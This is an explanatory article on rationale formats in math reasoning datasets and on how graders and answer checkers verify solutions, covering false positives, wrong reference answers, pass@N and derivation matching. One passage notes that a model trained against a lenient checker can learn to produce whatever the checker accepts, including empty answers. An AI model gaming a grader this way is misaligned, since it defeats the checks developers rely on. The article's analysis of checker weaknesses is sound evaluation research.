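# Equations, programs and natural-language rationales as supervision for math reasoning, and what each lets a grader check

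## Three ways to record how a math problem was solved

Developers train and test AI systems on math using datasets of problems and answers. Many of these datasets also include a rationale for each problem, which records the steps from the problem to its final answer. A rationale can be an equation, a computer program or an explanation in ordinary language. Its form affects how much of the reasoning a computer can check on its own. It also affects what a model learns, since a model trained on rationales learns to write similar ones.

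A grader is the fixed rule, program, person or other model that determines whether a solution is acceptable. The simplest graders check only the final answer and accept the solution if that answer equals the reference answer, the one given in the dataset. This outcome is called an answer match.

The word "rationale" once had a narrower meaning. *Program Induction by Rationale Generation* (2017), which introduced the dataset AQuA-RAT, used it for natural-language explanations with some algebra, like those examiners expect from students. Lu, Qiu and colleagues list equations and programs as well as natural language under "Rationale" in the table of datasets in *A Survey of Deep Learning for Mathematical Reasoning* (2022).

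### One problem in three forms

Pens come in packs of 4. Mia buys 4 packs and gives away 8 pens. How many pens are left?

As an equation, the solution is

x = 4·4 − 8

which gives x = 8. As a short Python program, it is

```python
packs = 4
pens_per_pack = 4
given_away = 8
pens_left = packs * pens_per_pack - given_away
print(pens_left)
```

which prints 8. In ordinary language it takes two sentences: "Mia buys 4 packs of 4 pens, which makes 16 pens. She gives away 8 of them, so 8 pens are left."

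The equation is the most compact, and it does not record which 4 is the number of packs. The program names every number, which helps a human reader, but Python ignores what the names mean and would still print 8 if `pens_per_pack` were renamed `bananas`. The explanation includes what each number counts and the order of events, but a computer cannot run it.

Now suppose someone adds the two 4s and forgets the pens that Mia gave away. The equation becomes x = 4 + 4, the program adds `packs` to `pens_per_pack`, and the explanation reads "4 packs and 4 pens make 8 pens." All three give the correct answer, 8, so a grader that checks only the final answer accepts them. Each is a false positive, meaning a solution that reaches the correct answer through faulty reasoning. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) uses the term for such solutions when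 a model writes them. Older papers on equations and programs usually call them "spurious".

Graders can also reject sound solutions, which are called false negatives. For example, one could reason that 8 pens are 2 packs, so Mia keeps 2 of her 4 packs, which hold 8 pens. A grader that accepts only the equation x = 4·4 − 8 would reject this solution. A crude rule that checks for the character "8" would reject the answer "eight pens". Wrong reference answers also cause false negatives, and better answer comparison cannot fix those.

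### Four questions for a grader

"Is this solution correct?" runs together several questions that a grader can ask separately:

1. Does the rationale compute? A solver has to find a value for the equation, or the program has to run and return one.
2. Does the result match the reference answer?
3. Does the rationale represent the problem? Its numbers and operations have to correspond to quantities and events in the story.
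4. Does each step follow from the ones before?

The faulty sum 4 + 4 = 8 is valid arithmetic and its result matches the correct answer, but it misrepresents the problem, because adding the number of packs to the number of pens per pack doesn't count anything in the story. Other faulty rationales represent the problem well but contain errors in the steps. One example is "Four packs of 4 pens make 18 pens. Mia gives away 8, so 8 are left." The operations are right, multiplication and then subtraction, but both calculations are wrong. The final answer is still correct because the errors cancel.

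Arithmetic slips cannot occur in the Python version, because the interpreter does the multiplication. An equation solver gives the same protection. For equations and programs, a machine can therefore check whether the rationale computes and whether the result matches, with very little computation. A grader can also extract and compare the final answer from a natural-language explanation, but a person or a model has to read the steps to check them. Deciding whether a rationale represents the problem is harder in all three forms, because it requires understanding the problem text, which the interpreter and solver are not given.

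### The datasets of 2014 to 2022

Lu and colleagues classify datasets from a period when most were small by current standards. The table gives their figures for nine of the best-known ones.

| Dataset | Year | Problems | Rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alg514 | 2014 | 514 | Equation |
| Math23K | 2017 | 23,162 | Equation |
| Ape210K | 2020 | 210,488 | Equation |
| MathQA | 2019 | 37,297 | Program |
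| MathQA-Python | 2021 | 23,914 | Python program |
| Līla | 2022 | 134,000 | Python program |
| AQuA-RAT | 2017 | 100,000 | Natural language |
| GSM8K | 2021 | 8,792 | Natural language |
| MATH | 2021 | 12,500 | Natural language |

Equations were the most common way to record a solution. *Why are NLP Models Fumbling at Elementary Math?* (Sundaram, Gurajada and colleagues, 2022) surveys 23 datasets of word problems (short stories with numbers), and 17 of them record an equation. The survey identifies Alg514 as the first dataset for statistical solvers. Each Alg514 entry consists of a question, a set of equations and a final answer.

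AQuA-RAT added explanations on a large scale. It combines 34,202 multiple-choice problems like those in graduate admission tests with about 70,000 more that crowd workers were paid to write. The explanations were meant to help a model discover programs. An answer alone leaves far too many candidate programs to search through, and the intermediate results in an explanation narrow the search. *MathQA* (Amini, Gabriel and colleagues, 2019) reported incorrect solutions among the problems, and rationales with few or none of the necessary steps. For about 37,000 of the problems, it replaced the explanations with programs that crowd workers assembled from 58 operations. MathQA-Python later converted such programs to Python.

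A dataset's makers choose the form, and the same problem can be recorded in several. For *Līla*, Mishra, Finlayson and colleagues (2022) took 20 existing datasets and gave every question at least one Python program, 358,769 in total. Where a dataset already had some formal annotation, they wrote rules to convert it. Where it had only answers or free text, people with programming and high-school mathematics skills wrote the programs.

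For GSM8K, Cobbe and colleagues hired people to write grade-school problems that take two to eight steps, along with solutions in their own words. They added marks that let a calculator do the arithmetic. They chose natural language because they considered it the most generally useful format. They estimated that fewer than 2 percent of the problems contain errors serious enough to invalidate them.

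### Training on a rationale and grading one

A dataset's rationales can give a model something to imitate or help a grader judge new solutions. The makers of these datasets mostly used them for imitation. Cobbe and colleagues scored a test solution by its final answer. *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (2021), the source of MathQA-Python, counted a program as accurate if it returned the correct answer. Mishra and colleagues wrote that the chain of reasoning deserves evaluation at least as much as the answer does, and collected programs for that reason. To avoid penalizing different but valid methods, they nevertheless compared only the programs' outputs, so 4 + 4 passes the pens problem.

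Cobbe and colleagues found that a model with 6 billion parameters reached 20.6% accuracy when trained to write rationales, but 5.2% when trained to give only the final answer.

The two uses also differ in how much error they tolerate. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six open language models from the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes a collection of about 250 million math problems. The models Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS-120B wrote solutions totaling roughly 1.2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). The team deliberately did not check these solutions against reference answers. During this stage of training, every token is an example of what should follow the preceding text. If a solution contains "2+2=5", the 5 is one bad example among thousands of good ones, and discarding the whole solution would waste the rest and reduce variety.

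This argument is reasonable for training data but would make no sense as a grading policy, because a grader gives one verdict on a whole solution and a single wrong token may decide it. The evidence for the training argument is also indirect, since the team relies on its models' strong scores on math benchmarks, which also reflect the rest of the training data.

### The open training sets of 2025 and 2026

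Language models wrote nearly all of the rationales in the large open collections of the past two years. The practice is somewhat older. *TinyGSM* (2023) prompted a model for ten new problems similar to a given one, each with a complete Python program as its solution.

*AIMO-2 Winning Solution* (Moshkov, Hanley and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenMathReasoning, a dataset with 540,000 problems from the forums of the Art of Problem Solving, a community for competition mathematics. The open-weight models DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B wrote its 3.2 million natural-language solutions. In another 1.7 million solutions, a model reasons in words, runs some Python code and continues from the output. In early attempts, the code often repeated a calculation that the text had already done, so for the first batch the team kept only solutions in which the code added something new and substantial.

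The mixed form has since become common. Du, Toshniwal and colleagues (2025), in *Nemotron-Math*, released 7.5 million solutions to 347,000 problems, all generated by gpt-oss-120b. About 3.9 million use Python and 3.6 million are text only. The training data in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) includes 1.8 million samples with Python and 2.6 million without. In all these collections, equations appear within the text rather than as a separate kind of rationale. A smaller body of data consists of formal proofs, which a proof checker can verify line by line. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) reports 300,000 examples in the proof language Lean.

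Datasets usually accept a solution only if its final answer matches the expected one, but some apply this test less strictly than others. The OpenMathReasoning team removed every solution that didn't reach the expected answer, which cut its natural-language solutions from 5.2 million to 3.2 million. *OpenThoughts* (2025) describes two datasets. The first, which has 89,000 math questions, went through a similar filter, but its successor includes 200,000 unverified samples of math and code. OpenR1-Math-220k has two to four DeepSeek-R1 solutions per problem, and according to *Unified Data Selection for LLM Reasoning* (2026), it guarantees only that at least one of them reaches the correct answer.

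Even a strict answer check lets through some solutions with faulty reasoning. Aichberger, Goliński and colleagues (2026) state in *Diverse Alternative Reasoning Traces for Hard Math Problems* that their answer check does not establish that every intermediate step is valid. Their method starts from a failed attempt and has the model propose a different step at an uncertain point. The model sees the reference answer while doing this but is told not to reveal it. A matching answer is therefore probably weaker evidence of sound reasoning than if the model had found it unaided.

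Reference answers increasingly come from models. In OpenMathReasoning, 350,000 of the 540,000 problems either began as proof exercises or had no answer that the team could extract from the forum. For these, the most common answer among the models' solutions became the reference. Du and colleagues used a similar vote for problems without a forum answer, and also replaced a posted answer when none of the model's 16 solutions matched it. They checked some of the replaced answers by hand and found them typically noisy or incomplete, so the vote may well be an improvement. But if most of the sampled solutions share a mistake, the wrong answer becomes the reference, and a correct solution is marked wrong.

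Proofs need a different test because they often have no final answer to compare. In *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) released 414,890 examples for training on olympiad problems. DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote the initial proofs, and model verifiers scored them 0, 0.5 or 1. Most of the examples train a model to grade, since they are assessments of proofs or assessments of those assessments. The other 126,514 are proofs or revisions of proofs.

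Reinforcement learning can train a model without stored rationales, because the model writes its own solutions and receives a reward for good ones. *TRACE* (2026) describes a run on 40,315 competition-level problems in which the model could use a Python interpreter. The reward was 1 if the final answer matched the reference answer and 0 otherwise, regardless of the intermediate steps.

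## What a correct final answer shows about the reasoning

Most of the filters, scores and rewards described above depend on whether the final answer matches a reference answer. A match is weaker evidence of correct reasoning when the comparison or the reference answer is less reliable, or when faulty reasoning reaches the right answer more often.

### Extracting, normalizing and comparing answers

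An answer checker is the part of a grader that decides whether a solution's final answer equals the reference answer. It usually works in three steps. Suppose the reference answer is 1/2 and a solution ends with "The probability is 0.50."

The checker first extracts the answer. Many developers ask the model to put its final answer in a box, using a command from the typesetting language LaTeX, so that the checker can ignore everything else. Without a box, the checker needs another rule for finding the answer. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of checker errors, cites a case where differences in extraction alone shifted scores on the MATH dataset by up to 10 points.

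The checker then normalizes both answers by removing differences that don't affect the meaning, such as spaces, dollar signs around a formula or a final period. Here, "0.50." becomes "0.5".

The last step is to compare the answer with the reference answer. If the reference is "1/2", a checker that compares character by character rejects 0.5, while one that compares numerical values accepts it. Answers with variables need a symbolic comparison, which uses algebra software to test whether expressions such as (x + 1)² and x² + 2x + 1 are equivalent. Some checkers try all three methods in turn. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, tested one that looks for identical strings, then for numbers that differ by at most one part in 10,000, and then for equivalent expressions.

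A numerical comparison needs a tolerance because solutions round their results, but a relative tolerance allows larger errors for larger answers. A tolerance of one part in 10,000 allows an error of 1 when the reference answer is 10,000. Xin gave this checker answers that were off by one. It rejected them all when the reference answer was below 10,000 and accepted them all when it was 10,000 or more. This is a serious flaw for counting problems, where off-by-one errors are common.

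Symbolic comparison can fail because the checker doesn't use the question. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a problem asks for an angle and the checker rejects the model's answer of 45° when the reference answer is π/4.

### How often answer checkers err

A checker can reject a correct answer or accept a wrong one. Papers on checkers also call the second error a false positive. The final answer is wrong in that case, whereas adding 4 and 4 in the pen example gave the correct answer, 8.

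Rule-based checkers err mostly by rejecting correct answers. Gupta and Joshi cite one that rejected 10.4% of correct answers on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from MATH, and accepted no wrong ones. Huang and colleagues tested three widely used rule-based checkers on solutions from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. They used GPT-4o to label which answers were correct, and its labels closely matched those of two people on a sample of 1,000. The table shows the share of correct answers each checker accepted. Skywork-OR1 is a harder collection of math problems, and WebInstruct-Verified extends to subjects such as physics and finance.

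| Checker | MATH | Skywork-OR1 | WebInstruct-Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verl (mainly string matching) | 92% | 78% | 35% |
| Qwen-Math | 95% | 86% | 58% |
| Math-Verify | 95% | 88% | 47% |
| general-verifier (a language model) | 98% | 96% | not reported |
| Math-Verify, then general-verifier | over 99% | 98% | not reported |

At least 98% of the answers that the rule-based checkers accepted were correct. The checkers rejected correct answers more often when the problems were harder and when the models being graded were stronger. Huang and colleagues attribute the trend with stronger models to complex problems that only those models can solve.

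Many rejections have trivial causes. Xin rewrote 4,990 reference answers in ways that cannot change their meaning and ran four checkers on the resulting pairs. The checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewritten answers. Two settings of the Math-Verify library disagreed on about half of the pairs. Under the default setting, spaces and punctuation accounted for 93% of the failures, and a period at the end was often enough to cause one. Two reported scores may therefore not be comparable if they come from different checkers. The figures don't predict how many real solutions a checker would reject, because models don't produce these variants equally often.

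*TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that 38.5% of 226,000 answers rejected by a rule-based checker were correct. The most common cause of these mistaken rejections was ordinary language in either the model's answer or the reference answer, followed by formatting and notation. The 38.5% is a share of rejections, so it can be high even if the checker rarely rejects a correct answer. If a model answers 900 of 1,000 problems correctly, and the checker rejects all 100 wrong answers and 5% of the correct ones, then 45 of its 145 rejections (31%) are mistakes.

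A language model can read the question and work out that 45° equals π/4. *Rethinking Math Reasoning Evaluation* (Yosef, Anschel and colleagues, 2026) documents failures of symbolic comparison in two popular frameworks, Lighteval and SimpleRL, and proposes using a language model instead. But such checkers tend to accept too many wrong answers. One that Gupta and Joshi cite accepted 33.6% of wrong answers on MATH-500 and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. Another model they discuss accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones.

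Huang and colleagues report much better figures for model-based checkers. On Skywork-OR1, 98% of the answers that general-verifier accepted were correct. Part of the difference may come from the share of answers that were correct to begin with. If 900 of 1,000 answers are correct, and a checker accepts all of those and a third of the wrong ones, about 96% of the answers it accepts will be correct. A harder test uses only the answers that Math-Verify did not accept. On that test, 79% of the answers that a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model accepted were correct, compared with 90% for general-verifier.

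Some model-based checkers accept answers with no content. Huang and colleagues paired 471 problems with worthless answers, such as a lone "{". Qwen2.5-Math-7B accepted 29.7% of the answers made of such symbols, while the larger Qwen2.5-72B accepted 0.4%. These models date from 2024, and current ones probably do better. The weakness still matters for training, because developers often choose small checkers to save computation and a model can learn to produce whatever the checker accepts. Running the rule-based checker first and using a model only on its rejections, as in the last row of the table, recovers many correct answers, but the model can still accept wrong answers among those rejections.

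### When the reference answer is wrong

The best recent evidence on wrong reference answers comes from physics, where many benchmarks also grade only final answers. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists audit six benchmarks. They traced 194 of 308 apparent model errors to wrong reference answers or flawed questions, and another 95 to grader errors. Only 19 were real mistakes by the model. In one case, the grader gave the model no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6), although this equals the reference answer, √6P/18.

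For four of the benchmarks, the physicists looked only at questions on which the grader had rejected every attempt by GPT-5.6-Sol, so the counts don't show how common bad questions are overall. On CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 problems in condensed matter theory, the physicists repaired 29 questions or reference answers and dropped one question. After these changes, GPT-5.6-Sol's average score with the same grader rose from 61.0% to 87.2%.

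*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, with reference answers written by leading specialists. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, using web search and code, answered 49 correctly. At first the team thought several of those 49 answers were wrong. When the specialists rechecked the problems, they found subtle errors in their own solutions, and the corrected answers all matched the model's.

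As a model becomes more accurate, a mismatch with the reference answer becomes weaker evidence that the model is wrong. Suppose a model and a set of reference answers are each right on 95% of problems, independently, and their wrong answers never match. The model alone is wrong on 4.75% of problems, the reference alone on another 4.75%, and both on 0.25%. A mismatch is then as likely to involve a wrong reference answer as a wrong model answer.

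Rechecking mismatches between model answers and reference answers, as Chandra and colleagues did, finds only some of the wrong references. If the model makes the same mistake as the person who wrote the reference, the answers match and nobody has a reason to check the reference. This is a particular risk when the reference is the most common answer among a model's solutions, as it is for many problems in OpenMathReasoning.

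### What a match is worth

Now suppose that the reference answer is right and the checker makes no mistakes. Let s be the share of attempts with sound reasoning, and assume that sound reasoning always reaches the right answer. Let c be the probability that an attempt with faulty reasoning reaches it anyway. Sound attempts that match make up a share s of all attempts, and faulty attempts that match make up (1 − s)c. Among the matching solutions, the share with sound reasoning is therefore

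s / (s + (1 − s)c)

The table works this out for 1,000 attempts in three cases.

| s | c | Sound matches | Faulty matches | Faulty share of matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.05 | 800 | 10 | 1% |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 100 | 45 | 31% |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 100 | 180 | 64% |

In the first case, the model usually reasons well, and a correct final answer is nearly conclusive evidence of sound reasoning. In the second, each faulty attempt is no more likely to reach the correct answer, but there are many more faulty attempts, so nearly a third of the solutions with correct answers are faulty. The third case is a multiple-choice test with five options, in which every faulty attempt ends in a random choice. Accuracy rises from 14.5% in the second case to 28%, although the model's reasoning is no better. Some graders make it easier for faulty reasoning to get a correct answer. On MathQA, for example, a program's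 result counts as a choice of the nearest option.

The formula is simpler in terms of odds. Before anyone checks the answer, the odds that an attempt is sound are s to 1 − s. A match multiplies them by 1/c, which is 20 when c is 0.05 and 5 when c is 0.2. If s is 0.1, c must be below about 0.006 to keep the faulty share of matches below 5%.

A benchmark's makers can lower c by asking for answers that are hard to reach by accident. Chandra and colleagues did this by replacing formulas with numbers. One of their problems originally asked for the rate at which hypothetical particles called axions turn into photons in a material. They added values for the particle's mass, its speed and other quantities, and asked for the resulting rates. In other problems of this kind, some of the values are irrelevant. Asking for numbers also removed the need to compare formulas. The change does little to catch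 errors that don't affect the result, such as assuming a correct formula without justification.

For this reason, c can be much higher than the chance of a random guess. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a solution in which the model assumes three values of an unknown function and gets the right answer from them. Guessing a convenient special case often works on competition problems because the answer has to be the same for every case the problem allows.

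A checker that rejects some correct answers at random removes sound and faulty matches in equal proportion, so the faulty share stays the same. Accepting wrong answers raises that share. With s at 0.1 and c at 0.05, a checker with the error rates that Gupta and Joshi cite for the language model on MATH-500 would raise the faulty share of accepted solutions from 31% to about 80%, and most of those faulty solutions would have wrong answers.

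### Many samples, one match

The metric pass@N counts a problem as solved if the grader accepts at least one of N sampled solutions. A larger N gives a model more chances to find a sound solution, but also to reach the correct answer through faulty reasoning.

Take a problem on which the model never reasons soundly, so s is 0, and let c be 0.05. If the samples are independent, all N of them miss with probability 0.95^N, and the probability of at least one match is

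1 − 0.95^N

Suppose every solution a model samples for a problem is unsound, but each has an independent 5% chance of reaching the correct final answer. The chance that at least one does is 19% for 4 samples, 56% for 16 and 96% for 64. On a set of such problems, pass@64 would be about 96%, even though no solution was sound. If the chance per sample were 0.5%, pass@64 would still be about 27%.

Independence is a strong assumption, because samples from one model tend to repeat the same mistakes. Suppose c averages 0.05 because the model's usual mistake always gives the right answer on 5% of the problems and never does on the rest. Then pass@64 is 5%, the same as for one sample. Real cases presumably fall between this and independence.

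Wang and colleagues had people check solutions that Qwen2.5-Math-72B wrote for problems from the AIME, an American high-school competition, and found that some solutions with correct final answers had faulty reasoning. When only final answers were graded, pass@N, the share of problems for which at least one of N solutions is correct, was far higher than the score for best-of-N, in which a second model picks one of the N solutions. The gap was smaller when only sound solutions counted, so some of the improvement that a perfect choice among the samples seemed to offer came from faulty solutions. Across several sampling methods, the gap between the automatic scores and those based on human checks remained at larger values of N. The study did not include models that write long chains of reasoning, which are now standard.

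### Where the assumptions fail

The formula treats all attempts as equally likely to be sound, but an average can hide differences between easy and hard problems. Combining the first two cases in the table gives 955 matches, of which 55, or about 6%, are faulty, and 45 of those 55 come from the hard problems. Developers often select hard problems for reinforcement learning because a model learns little from problems it always solves. Xu and colleagues, for example, required that Llama-3.1-8B solve their training problems at most 20% of the time. In such a selection, the faulty share of matches may be well above the average for the full dataset.

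Sound reasoning also doesn't always lead to the reference answer. Ansari and colleagues describe a problem about the energy of a quantum system that didn't specify which of two standard conventions to use. The two conventions give energies that differ by a factor of four, so a sound solution could miss the reference answer. If the reference answer is wrong, only faulty solutions can match it.

The value of s also depends on what counts as sound, since a stricter or more lenient standard would change the share of the same solutions judged faulty. Wang and colleagues told their annotators to reject solutions that skip essential steps, even if everything written is true, but let them ignore small errors that don't affect the answer.

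A correct final answer is the weakest evidence of sound reasoning when the model has memorized it. The model can then write almost any reasoning and still finish with the right number, so c in the formula is close to 1 and a match barely changes the odds that the reasoning is sound. The same happens if the model sees the reference answer while writing its solution. Gupta and Joshi warn that some results on MATH-500 and the 2024 AIME may be unreliable because the Qwen2.5-Math models had probably seen the problems in training. Unpublished problems reduce this risk but may not remove it. Chandra and colleagues could not rule out that answers had leaked, because some of the specialists who wrote problems for them had used AI tools to solve those problems.

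## Equations: checking the solution, the system and the source of each number

An equation gives a grader more to check than a final answer does. The simplest check is to solve the predicted equations and compare the solution with the reference answer. A stricter check compares the predicted equations with reference equations, and the strictest also compares where in the problem text each number came from.

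The source of a number matters because the same value can appear in a problem with different meanings. *DRAW*, a report by Upadhyay and Chang on a dataset of 1,000 algebra problems, has an example about ages. Maria is four times as old as Kate, and four years ago she was six times as old. With m for Maria's age and n for Kate's, the equations are

m = 4n, m − 4 = 6(n − 4)

and the solution is m = 40, n = 10. The 4 in the first equation means "four times", while both 4s in the second mean "four years". A solver that confused the two would write exactly the same equations, so nobody could find the mistake by reading them.

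### Templates and derivations

The terms for describing such mistakes come from Kushman, Artzi and colleagues (2014), in *Learning to Automatically Solve Algebra Word Problems*, the paper that introduced Alg514. Their solver first chooses a template, which is an equation system with empty slots in place of the problem's numbers. It then fills each slot with a number from the text. The alignment is the record of which number went into which slot, and the template and alignment together form a derivation. One template for the age problem is

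m = A·n, m − B = C·(n − B)

In the correct alignment, "four times" fills A, "four years ago" fills B and "six times" fills C. Numbers that a solution needs but the text doesn't contain, such as the 0.01 that converts a percentage, stay in the template as constants.

Kushman and colleagues counted an average of about 4 million possible derivations per problem for a solver to choose from, although their count also includes the choice of a noun for each unknown. Some wrong derivations lead to the right answer.

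### Comparing solutions

Kushman and colleagues accepted a solution if it contained every number in the reference answer, in any order. The order has to be flexible because variable names are arbitrary, so a solver may use m for Kate's age. But if the reference answer is 10 and 40, the grader cannot tell which number the solver assigned to Kate's age.

This check also accepts equations that misrepresent the problem. Upadhyay and Chang (2016), in *Annotating Derivations*, discuss a problem with the correct system

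5m = 15n, 5m + 5n = 100

which gives m = 15 and n = 5. The system

m + 5 = n + 15, m + n = 15 + 5

has the same solution, although its first equation adds numbers that should multiply the unknowns.

### Comparing equation systems

Comparing equations character by character would reject many correct solutions. Kushman and colleagues give an example in which John's age exceeds Bill's by 3 years. Both j − 3 = b and j = b + 3 express this correctly. A grader therefore has to accept some rearrangements, but it can easily accept too many.

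If two linear systems have the same unknowns and the same single solution, algebra can always turn one into the other. For example, 5m = 15n and 5m + 5n = 100 give m = 15 and n = 5, so m + 5 = n + 15. A grader that accepted every valid algebraic consequence would therefore accept the wrong system above, and would be no stricter than one that compares solutions.

A more useful rule is for the grader to compare the systems one equation at a time. The grader may rearrange an equation or multiply both sides by a constant, but may not combine it with another equation. Dividing 5m + 5n = 100 by 5 gives m + n = 20, so the second equations match. The first equations reduce to m = 3n and m = n + 10, which differ, so the grader rejects the wrong system.

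Even this rule misses some faulty solutions. In another of Upadhyay and Chang's problems, the sum of 2 numbers is 25, and 12 less than 4 times one of them is 16 more than twice the other. The correct equations are

m + n = 25, 4m − 2n = 16 + 12

and their solver wrote

m + n = 25, 2m − n = 2 + 12

Both systems give 13 and 12. The solver's second equation is the correct one divided by two, so it passes an algebraic comparison. But the solver never used the 4 or the 16. It took the 2 in front of m from "2 numbers", the coefficient of n from "one of them", and the 2 on the right from "twice". These numbers produced an equivalent equation by coincidence.

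In a third problem, the larger of two numbers is 2 more than 4 times the smaller, and their sum is 67. The solver took the 2 from "two numbers" instead of "2 more than", but comparing equations cannot detect this error because the solver's equations, m − 4n = 2 and m + n = 67, were identical to the correct ones.

A solver can also reach the correct equations from the wrong template. The system 5m = 15n, 5m + 5n = 100 has five numbers, and the correct template has a separate slot for each. The template

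A·m = B·n, A·m + A·n = C

produces the same system if 5 fills A, but it treats three different quantities in the problem as one.

### Comparing derivations

Upadhyay and Chang's algorithm compares a predicted derivation with a reference derivation in four steps:

1. Count the number slots in both templates, and reject the prediction if the counts differ.
2. Try every way of pairing the slots of one template with those of the other. For each pairing, put the same random numbers into paired slots, solve both systems and compare the solutions. Keep the pairing only if the solutions agree in 10 rounds, each with new random numbers.
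3. If no pairing is left, the templates are not equivalent, so reject the prediction.
4. For each remaining pairing, check that paired slots take their numbers from the same place in the text. Accept the prediction if one pairing passes.

Their example of two equivalent templates is

P: m = A + B·n, m = C − n

Q: m + n = A, m − C·n = B

The three slots in template P can be paired with the three in template Q in six ways. Suppose the numbers for A, B and C in P are 1, 3 and 9. The equations are then m = 1 + 3n and m = 9 − n, which give m = 7 and n = 2. If each letter in P is paired with the same letter in Q, Q becomes m + n = 1 and m − 9n = 3, which give m = 1.2 and n = −0.2, so this pairing fails. If A, B and C in P are paired with B, C and A in Q, Q becomes m + n = 9 and m − 3n = 1, which again give m = 7 and n = 2, so this pairing goes on to the next round.

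Testing with random numbers avoids having to decide how much rearrangement to allow. A wrong system can share a solution with the correct one for a problem's original numbers, but it is very unlikely to do so for ten random sets. Equivalent templates agree every time, apart from rounding errors. If two non-equivalent templates had a one-in-ten chance of agreeing in each round, they would pass all ten rounds about once in 10 billion tries. Upadhyay and Chang found that more rounds did not change their results, and a manual check found no templates wrongly classified as equivalent.

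The number of pairings grows from 120 for five slots to 40,320 for eight, but the templates for these word problems usually have few enough slots to keep the number manageable.

Sometimes a problem mentions the same quantity twice, and either mention is a correct source for the number in the equation. For example, one problem asks how many liters of a 32% and a 12% sodium solution make 50 liters of a 20% solution, and it mentions both the 32% and the 12% twice. Annotators mark such pairs of mentions, and the last step of the algorithm accepts either one.

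In the problem where two numbers add up to 25, the solver's template was correct. Only 2 of the 120 pairings pass the random-number test: the one that pairs each slot with its counterpart, and the one that swaps the two numbers added on the right-hand side. In both pairings, the slot in front of m should contain the 4 from "4 times", but the solver filled it with the 2 from "2 numbers", so the algorithm rejects the derivation.

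The method also works on the pen problem, whose reference template is x = A·B − C, where A is the number of packs, B the number of pens per pack and C the number of pens given away. The faulty sum 4 + 4 has two slots instead of three, so it fails immediately. In the sound alternative, Mia gives away 8/4 = 2 packs and keeps the rest, which gives the template x = (A − C/B)·B. This equals A·B − C for any numbers, so the algorithm accepts it.

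Checking a solution against a single reference derivation can reject sound solutions when a problem contains redundant numbers. Suppose Ann walks 3 km to school and 3 km back, 6 km in all, and the question is how far she walks in 5 days. Both 6·5 and (3 + 3)·5 are right, but the first has two slots for numbers and the second has three, so a single reference derivation would cover only one of them.

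The algorithm also doesn't check what each unknown refers to. Kushman and colleagues aligned each unknown with a noun in the text, but Upadhyay and Chang's derivations cover only the numbers. A solver that gets the age equations right but then wrongly reports that Kate is 40 would still pass.

### What the annotation costs

Upadhyay and Chang added derivations to 2,346 problems from three datasets. These were Alg514, their own DRAW-1K, which has 1,000 problems from the same tutoring website as Alg514, and Dolphin-L, which has 832 problems that describe relations between numbers without a story.

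For most problems, a program can work out the alignment because each number in the equations matches only one number in the text. People had to resolve the ambiguous cases, which made up 21% of DRAW-1K, 23% of Alg514 and 35% of Dolphin-L. In a timed test on 50 ambiguous problems, annotators took an average of 4 minutes per problem to write a derivation from scratch, but 1 minute to resolve the ambiguities. At 1 minute each, the roughly 620 ambiguous problems would take about ten hours, not counting a later manual check of all the annotations. Annotators agreed in 92% of cases, and most disagreements were about which numbers were interchangeable.

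The template test also showed that the datasets were less varied than they seemed. When Upadhyay and Chang merged equivalent templates, the number of templates fell by at least 20% in each dataset. In DRAW, it initially fell from 332 to 244.

### Training on equations or on derivations

Upadhyay and Chang then trained two versions of the same solver. One received only equations and had to find a derivation that produced them, which could be the wrong one. The other received the annotated derivations. The table shows the percentage of test problems each version got right on three measures.

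| Dataset | Trained on | Solution accuracy | Equation accuracy | Derivation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alg514 | Equations | 76.2 | 72.7 | 75.5 |
| Alg514 | Derivations | 78.4 | 73.9 | 77.8 |
| DRAW-1K | Equations | 52.0 | 48.0 | 48.0 |
| DRAW-1K | Derivations | 55.0 | 48.0 | 53.0 |
| Dolphin-L | Equations | 55.1 | 50.1 | 44.2 |
| Dolphin-L | Derivations | 57.5 | 36.8 | 54.9 |

On Dolphin-L, the solver trained on equations found the right solution for 55.1% of the problems but the right derivation for only 44.2%. About a fifth of its correct solutions came from a derivation that the algorithm rejected, compared with 8% on DRAW-1K and 1% on Alg514. The share is probably highest on Dolphin-L because its problems are full of words like "two", "one" and "twice", which are easy to confuse.

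Training on derivations raised derivation accuracy on Dolphin-L by 10.7 points but solution accuracy by only 2.4, so a grader that checked only solutions would have missed most of the improvement. After this training, fewer than 5% of correct solutions had a rejected derivation.

The experiment is less conclusive as a comparison of the measures. Upadhyay and Chang assume that the solver trained on derivations is better, then judge each measure by how clearly it shows this. This favors derivation accuracy, which tests what that solver was trained to imitate. The DRAW-1K test set also has only 200 problems, so the 3-point gain in solution accuracy amounts to 6 problems.

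To measure equation accuracy without annotated derivations, the grader picks a random derivation that produces the reference equations and treats it as correct. The equation accuracy column therefore doesn't show a plain comparison of equations. Upadhyay and Chang based this method on the published code of Kushman and colleagues, which appears to use the first derivation that fits.

The derivation chosen as the grader's reference can be wrong. In one Alg514 problem, Mrs. Martin buys 3 coffees and 2 bagels, and Mr. Martin buys 2 coffees and 5 bagels. The reference took the number of Mr. Martin's coffees from Mrs. Martin's 2 bagels, so the grader would have rejected the correct derivation. Such errors explain how equation accuracy on Dolphin-L could fall from 50.1% to 36.8% while the other two measures rose. Equation accuracy measured by simply comparing equations could not be lower than derivation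 accuracy, because a correct derivation always produces correct equations.

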